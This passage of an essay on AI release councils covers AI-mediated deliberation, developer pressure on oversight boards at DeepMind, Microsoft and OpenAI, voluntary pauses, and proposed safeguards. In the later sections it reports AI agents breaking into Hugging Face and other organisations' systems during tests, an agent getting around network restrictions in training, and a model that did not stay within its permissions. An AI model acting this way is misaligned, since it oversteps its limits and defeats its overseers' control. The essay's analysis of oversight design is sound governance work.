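4. The system produced revised statements. The participants ranked them and then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

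The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the AI system's. Participants preferred the AI system's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The comparison also had no round of criticism and revision, which is a large part of a good mediator's work. The result shows that the system could draft well, but not that it could replace an experienced negotiator.

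The participants' views also moved closer together. If 80% of a group agrees with a proposal and 20% disagrees, the difference is 60 percentage points. This difference grew by about eight points on average after the AI-mediated sessions, but didn't change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. Tessler and colleagues found a similar shift in an exploratory analysis of rounds in which the human mediator's statement won, so the private drafting procedure may have contributed more to the shift than the AI did.

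Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But people who changed their minds moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. A dissenter on a council could likewise have their view well represented in the written statement and still lose the vote.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online assembly in three one-hour sessions, with 200 people who resembled the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no experts, and the system couldn't check facts, so uninformed opinions could produce an uninformed statement. The participants also had little to gain from misleading the mediator, unlike a developer with billions of dollars at stake.

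### Criticism and later systems

Later researchers have mostly criticised the Habermas Machine or built on it. None of the 2025 and 2026 work described here repeated its comparison with human mediators.

Some critics think the tool has the wrong aim. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because Habermas never said that discussion should be steered towards agreement. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) complained that the tool gives humans a secondary role. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) went further in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, arguing that faith in such technology takes the politics out of political conflict. This criticism is strongest where a consensus text hides a conflict. For example,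 a statement that "access should expand responsibly" could win every vote on a council without settling whether the developer may release the model.

In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler and others raised some of the same concerns. They warned that statements for very large groups might become short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included invented ones. They suggested splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table and combining the results in stages that participants could inspect. A council of nine or twelve can check a summary more easily, because its members can read everything the others wrote. Another of the essay's suggestions suits it better. A human mediator could use the system for first drafts and edit them before showing them to the group.

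More recent experiments suggest that using AI to support dissenters can backfire. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 96 Korean participants in groups of four. In each group, three senior members held the majority view and one junior member held the minority view. When an AI system posted its own counterarguments, the juniors felt less isolated and more satisfied. In a second version, the system reworded the junior's private views and mixed them with its own arguments to hide who had written them. The juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors discounted messages they thought came from a machine. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which studied the same two designs, adds that seniors saw the system's position drift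 towards the group's consensus and so trusted it less.

This evidence is limited because it comes from only 24 groups, but the second version resembles what a caucus mediator does. The other members may ignore a hospital delegate's objection if it reaches them only as an anonymous line in an AI draft, and they would find a signed dissent harder to dismiss.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people, who otherwise have to read, write and come back however fast the mediator works. *Agora* (2026) uses interviews with real people to predict how a population would react to a policy change, so that users can practise finding a consensus. A council member could rehearse a compromise this way before proposing it. It would be a mistake for a release council to let AI representatives reach the compromise, because its members have to answer for the result.

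### When the developer's model does the mediating

Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models, built the Habermas Machine. If a council used a Google system to mediate a decision about a Google model, Google would have an influence over the outcome that would not appear in the council's voting rules.

The influence could begin with the drafts. Suppose the system writes 32 possible decisions, and 30 of them would allow release and differ only in the conditions. Even if the vote is fair, members have little chance to choose to block the model. The system's predictions of what each member wants could also be wrong in ways that favour the developer. These errors would matter a great deal because, in tests of the Habermas Machine, the predictions and the simulated election appeared to contribute most to producing statements that people endorsed.

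A model trained on the developer's documents might describe the company's safeguards more favourably than an outsider would, even if nobody at the company intended it to. The problem is worse if the model under review is also the mediator, because the council has to find out, among other things, whether that model behaves deceptively.

Tessler and colleagues looked for bias and found no evidence that slanted statements explained the shift in people's views. That is reassuring for debates about British politics, but the Habermas Machine had no connection to their outcome.

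Confidentiality is a separate problem, because a caucus mediator learns what each member would settle for. If the developer could read the mediator's conversations on its own servers, it would know that the hospital delegate who publicly demanded 180 days would accept 60.

A rival's model isn't a neutral alternative, because a rival may gain if the council blocks the system. An older model that the council runs on its own computers would be a better choice, and it needn't be especially powerful. In the 2024 study, a small, dated model trained for mediation did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer and larger model that the researchers had only given instructions. The council could also let members add their own drafts to the ballot and have a human mediator check that every serious option appears on it. If the stakes are high and the council has only a dozen members, hiring a good human mediator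 may be simplest.

### What mediation can't remove

Even a perfect mediator will not resolve every disagreement. Two members may understand each other completely and still disagree about how much risk to patients is acceptable. The unchanged views on Brexit suggest that disagreement is most likely to persist on questions where people have held firm positions for years.

Other disagreements last because one side has nothing to gain from ending them. A developer that can release its model if the talks fail already understands the hospitals' fears, so explaining them better won't make it give up three points. It would do so only if failed talks no longer left it free to release the model, if a vote could override it, or if it were offered something it values.

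Some factual disputes also can't be settled before the council has to decide. Members may disagree about whether a model would still follow instructions after a year of running a company's networks, and they can't find out from a 30-day test. They can start with a small release and monitor it, but they have to decide how much to risk before they know the answer.

Mediation helps least when a member thinks nobody should build superintelligence. A longer waiting period or a stricter audit can't win that member over, because accepting either would concede that the system may eventually be used. A mediator can make sure that the other members understand the objection and that it appears in the record, and then the council has to vote.

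## Whether a council can hold against speed, money and secrecy

After a council votes to hold a system back, the developer still has to comply. That is easy if the model is late anyway, but harder when every day of delay costs revenue, a rival is about to launch, or nobody outside the company would notice a breach. Between 2014 and 2023, three bodies with some power over AI companies' most capable systems came under this kind of pressure, and none clearly withstood it.

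### DeepMind's agreement with Google

Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, the two companies had signed a contract the previous year called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It would put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was built, under a panel called the Ethics Board. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of the technology. Hodson did not report who would decide that AGI had arrived.

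DeepMind seems to have given up money for Google's promise of a neutral board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, said that to the best of his knowledge Google had not made the highest offer, and that DeepMind chose Google partly because it agreed to the board (*Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, The Guardian, 2017).

The public learned about the board from a leak. In January 2016, Demis Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened its ethics board, an internal body whose main purpose at that stage was to educate its members. A year later, DeepMind still refused to say who the members were, what they discussed or whether they had officially met. Nick Bostrom defended the silence to The Guardian, arguing that for a board concerned with long-term questions, doing the job well mattered more than doing it quickly. In 2019 a source told Hodson that DeepMind's three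 founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, all sat on the board. In *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates*, 9to5Google presumed that the contract still applied after Google reorganised itself under a parent company, Alphabet.

The founders also wanted more independence for DeepMind as a whole, and considered a legal structure that nonprofits use because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the attempt was over. He also told them that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. It is unclear whether this was the board from the 2014 deal. If it was, Google executives had gained a majority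 on a panel meant to limit Google.

DeepMind had little to bargain with. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million, so it could not have paid its employees without its owner's money. Hodson thought Hassabis had informal power instead, because researchers were loyal to him and DeepMind's successes brought Google good publicity. But that kind of power depends on the person who holds it, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that he was moving to a role focused more on science. Koray Kavukcuoglu said his main concern was delivering DeepMind's Gemini models, and that the company had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

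DeepMind's health projects also had a public panel, whose unpaid members could speak freely about what they saw. That freedom didn't stop Google from moving DeepMind's commercial health work into a health division of its own, which it announced in November 2018.

The Ethics Board shows that a council needs published terms. Outsiders could not object to a breach of an agreement they had never read, so the founders had no allies when they negotiated with the company that funded them.

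### The test in India

The Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a submission to the British government, was much closer to a release council. Microsoft and OpenAI set up its procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. If a model crossed one, the board had to review it before its first release or a later deployment. Staff wrote up the model's risks, the tests they had run and the safeguards they had added. Microsoft then separately reviewed any product that used the model. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

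Microsoft had already tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public without waiting for this review, as Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in a New Yorker investigation in April 2026. Microsoft ran the test in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, although OpenAI had advised against it, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, found out when an employee took her aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Sam Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, as saying the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

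Microsoft's account changed. In 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, based on "earlier models". Microsoft later denied to the New York Times that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had. A warning sign had been public since 23 November 2022, when a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not verify the chatbot's replies, and this version of Sydney may not have run on GPT-4.

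More evidence came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the model in India posed no major risk but that the company needed safety processes people would reliably follow, CryptoRank reported. McCauley said Altman had once told the board that three variants of ChatGPT had been through the safety board when only one had, according to Courthouse News. ForkLog described what may be the same episode, in which Altman assured the directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved the features of a coming model. Helen Toner, another director, asked for the paperwork and found no approval for the most controversial features.

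Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, according to Windows Central. Musk owns a competing AI company and had an interest in making OpenAI look careless, but that doesn't make the sworn witnesses wrong. The jury rejected his lawsuit in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The verdict does not settle whether anyone bypassed the safety board, because the case was about OpenAI's duties as a charity. The judge told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (AP, *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026).

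Campbell's point that the model was fairly harmless supports two opposite conclusions. Perhaps Microsoft skipped the review only because little was at stake and would have waited for a dangerous model. Or perhaps a company that won't wait when little is at stake is even less likely to wait when a product is worth billions. One case isn't enough to tell which is right.

A council can't stop a company that already has the model and the servers to run it. Microsoft had both, so the board's review depended on its cooperation. OpenAI could have delivered the model in encrypted form and released the key only after the board approved the test.

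### OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not publish all its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had compiled seventy pages of internal messages about the conduct of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to thezvi, Sutskever was so afraid of Altman that he sent them to the other directors as disappearing messages.

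Toner later said in a deposition for the Musk case that OpenAI's original nonprofit mission was "deeply related" to safety, and that safety had a lower priority once the company had a for-profit arm. Together with her discovery of the missing approvals, this suggests that the directors could no longer trust what they heard from Altman, whom they were supposed to oversee. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been launched without any communication with them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Because nobody had told the directors about the release, they had little chance of stopping it.

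Altman went home and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He said his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, had her own complaints about Altman but wanted him to stay. She pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

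Altman returned within days. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* attributed his return to the staff revolt and pressure from powerful backers, including Microsoft. Toner and McCauley left the board. A later investigation into the allegations produced no written report, according to Tech Brew, so the public never received the explanation Murati had asked for.

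The directors had used their most drastic power, which threatened everyone's job and every investor's money at once. A council that can delay one model asks much less of the people its decision affects. A council needs a power narrow enough to use, and OpenAI's safety committee now has one. It is unclear whether staff and investors would accept a long delay to the company's most valuable model.

### Companies that stopped by themselves

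The events of 2026 count against the simple view that an AI company never stops when stopping is expensive.

- After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.
- In September OpenAI went further and paused the training, testing and running of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. Press Trust of India traced this to a training run on 20 September in which an agent got around network restrictions. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites.
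- OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it had permission to do, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal.
- Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' cyberattack abilities. Mynavi News later reported that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

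No outside council ordered any of this. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example, because OpenAI had a finished model and a release date but gave up the revenue. Supporters of self-regulation can fairly argue that a release council would have reached the same decision more slowly.

However, OpenAI also decides when to start again. It said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and no outsider has to agree. Most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong in public, when senators and journalists were watching. Outsiders cannot know how many similar warnings led to no pause, since a company rarely announces that it has carried on.

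A promise to pause is weaker evidence than an actual pause. Anthropic used to promise that it would stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer. It still paused some of its work that summer.

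OpenAI's history has similar examples. Its charter contained a "merge and assist" clause, under which it would stop competing with a rival that was closer to building AGI safely and help that rival instead. When Microsoft invested in 2019, it received a veto over any such merger, according to Tech Brew. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on controlling superintelligence. Four people who worked on or closely with that team told the New Yorker that it got 1% to 2%. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's joint head, Jan Leike, complained without success and resigned in May 2024, and that OpenAI then disbanded the team. OpenAI denies reserving better hardware for profitable work.

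### A gate at public release would come too late

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI's September incident happened during training. A council that met only to approve public releases would have had no say in these tests or the training.

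Moving the council's decision earlier creates a different problem, because the council needs test results to judge a model, but the tests can do harm. The table shows what the council would know at four possible decision points.

| When the council decides | What it would know | What it could still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The size of the run, the safeguards and how the previous model behaved | Almost everything, though it would have to guess what the model will be able to do |
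| Before tests in which the model uses tools or networks | Early automated scores and the design of the test environment | Escapes during testing |
| Before internal deployment | The results of those tests | Harm from use inside the company, including unsafe work on the next model |
| Before external deployment | All the tests and the company's own experience with the model | Misuse by customers, and publication of the weights |

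A council could not vote on every test, because a developer runs too many. But it could approve rules for the test environment, have an outside engineer check the network restrictions before a dangerous test begins, and decide in advance what would require stopping a test.

Stopping rules might have helped in June, when OpenAI staff noticed suspicious activity but let the test continue. A rule could have halted the test after any unexplained connection to the outside world until somebody outside the team agreed to restart it. Staff would then have had to argue for continuing, and the test would have stayed off if nobody acted. Such a rule would also stop many harmless tests, so engineers would be tempted to describe odd connections as explained.

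### Thirty days to review, and a new model every five weeks

Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It then released Opus 5 in July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and, as Reuters reported, Opus 5.5 on 22 September. That is three releases in the 105 days after the report, or one every 35 days on average.

The average number of reviews in progress equals the number of models that arrive each day multiplied by the days each review takes. If three developers each released a model every 35 days, a 30-day review would give a council

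(3 ÷ 35) × 30 ≈ 2.6

cases at any one time. A 90-day review would give it about 7.7. A staffed regulator could manage either number. A company board that met a few times a year could not, and a citizens' assembly that needed four months for one question would fall behind at once.

Many releases differ little from the model before them, so a council could review only those that cross a capability threshold and let its staff handle the rest. This would cut the workload but give more power to whoever measures whether a model has crossed the threshold. The council could also spread its work over the year through regular assessments of the kind Toner proposed, though it would need people inside the company to do this.

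### Evaluators inside the company

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps to slow AI progress. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the pace of development, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

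The order makes sense, because companies can't keep to a common pace unless each can check that the others are doing so. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Amodei wanted the evaluators to have "employee-like access", enough to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". An embedded evaluator could presumably read incident reports, look at a test environment before anyone switches it on and ask an engineer why a result had changed, whereas an ordinary outside tester might receive a finished model a month before release.

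Such evaluators would give a council evidence that doesn't pass through the chief executive. They could compare the models in use with the approvals on file, which would show within hours that a company had submitted one variant instead of three. They would also have provided a second check on the suspicious activity in June. They would have been less useful in the Indian case, because Microsoft ran that test. Evaluators would also need access to a developer's partners.

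Outside testers also need somebody to act on what they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, told Rubio-Licht that testers "can't change companies' behavior" alone. She also wanted measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to people outside the company, a duty to fix the problems, and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, she warned, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise". Rubio-Licht concluded that a developer whose model fails should have to fix it or not release it. A release council with binding power could impose that requirement.

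The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI backed it in September. A legal requirement would be clearly better than a voluntary promise, because a company can withdraw a promise when the evaluators become inconvenient.

Musk suggested that the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find flaws, but they would also have reason to exaggerate them, or to go easy on one another in the hope of the same treatment. Their reports could be useful evidence, as long as somebody else judged them.

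Evaluators who spend months working with a developer's staff may come to see problems the way the staff do. A council could more easily protect their independence if it chose and paid them, rotated them between companies and received their reports at the same time as management. A developer that shut them out would then automatically fail its review instead of gaining from the lack of evidence.

### What a lasting gate needs

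The record suggests five requirements.

- Legal force. A court should be able to stop a release that the council has refused, and defiance must cost more than it earns. Suppose a model is worth $100 million a day and a court needs 30 days to halt it. The developer would gain $3 billion by ignoring the council. If it saw only a 50% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be more than $6 billion to deter it.
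- Funds of its own. The developer should not be able to starve the council after an unwelcome decision. A levy on all frontier developers, paid years in advance, would work better than a yearly grant from one of them.
- Access to evidence. The council has to see test results and incident reports directly, and hear from employees without their managers' permission.
- Control over access to the model. Somebody other than the developer should have to act before a model can go into use, for example by releasing a decryption key or authorising a data centre to run it.
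- Rivals under the same rule. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a rival could extend it by about two thirds while one developer waited 90 days for approval.

Of these requirements, access to evidence is the best supported, because Toner, McCauley and Murati described false or missing information about safety reviews on at least two occasions. But all three were talking about the same company and chief executive.

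The case for giving a council control over access to the model rests mainly on the test in India. The case for independent funds rests on DeepMind's weak position and on Meta's Oversight Board, which has never had to rule on a frontier model. No release council with its own money has yet refused anything. The need for common rules is mostly inferred from Anthropic's change of policy and the theory of AI races.

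OpenAI's directors had full legal authority over Altman and lost, so legal force isn't sufficient. It isn't always necessary either, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without being forced to. Legal force probably matters most when a developer wants to go ahead, its staff agree, and only the council objects. None of the events described here is clearly such a case.

### Why a few cases can't decide it

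Three failures are weak evidence of a pattern. If councils held half the time, three in a row would still fail one time in eight, and these three attracted attention because something went wrong. A safety board that quietly stopped a bad release in 2022 might be unknown today.

Successes would also be hard to interpret at first. If developers obeyed ten out of ten costly refusals, the true rate of defiance could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After thirty out of thirty, it could be almost 10%. A council that refused two models a year would need fifteen years to reach thirty refusals, so researchers would have to combine results from many companies.

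Governments could require developers to register each refusal or delay of a release, what it cost, who ordered it and whether the model went into use anyway, including inside the company. Auditors could check the register against computer logs, since a developer that bypasses its council is unlikely to report it. If the FRONTIER Act passed and applied to the largest developers first, researchers could compare their delays and incidents with those of companies not yet covered. The comparison would be imperfect because the largest developers also build the most dangerous models.

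Some useful evidence exists but has not been published. Google could publish the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would show what powers the board had and whether anyone had changed them. OpenAI could publish its safety committee's decisions, with technical details removed, including the two formal delays that Zico Kolter mentioned in court. If the committee delayed those models when executives wanted to release them, that would be better evidence that a council can bind a company than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's management may have wanted.
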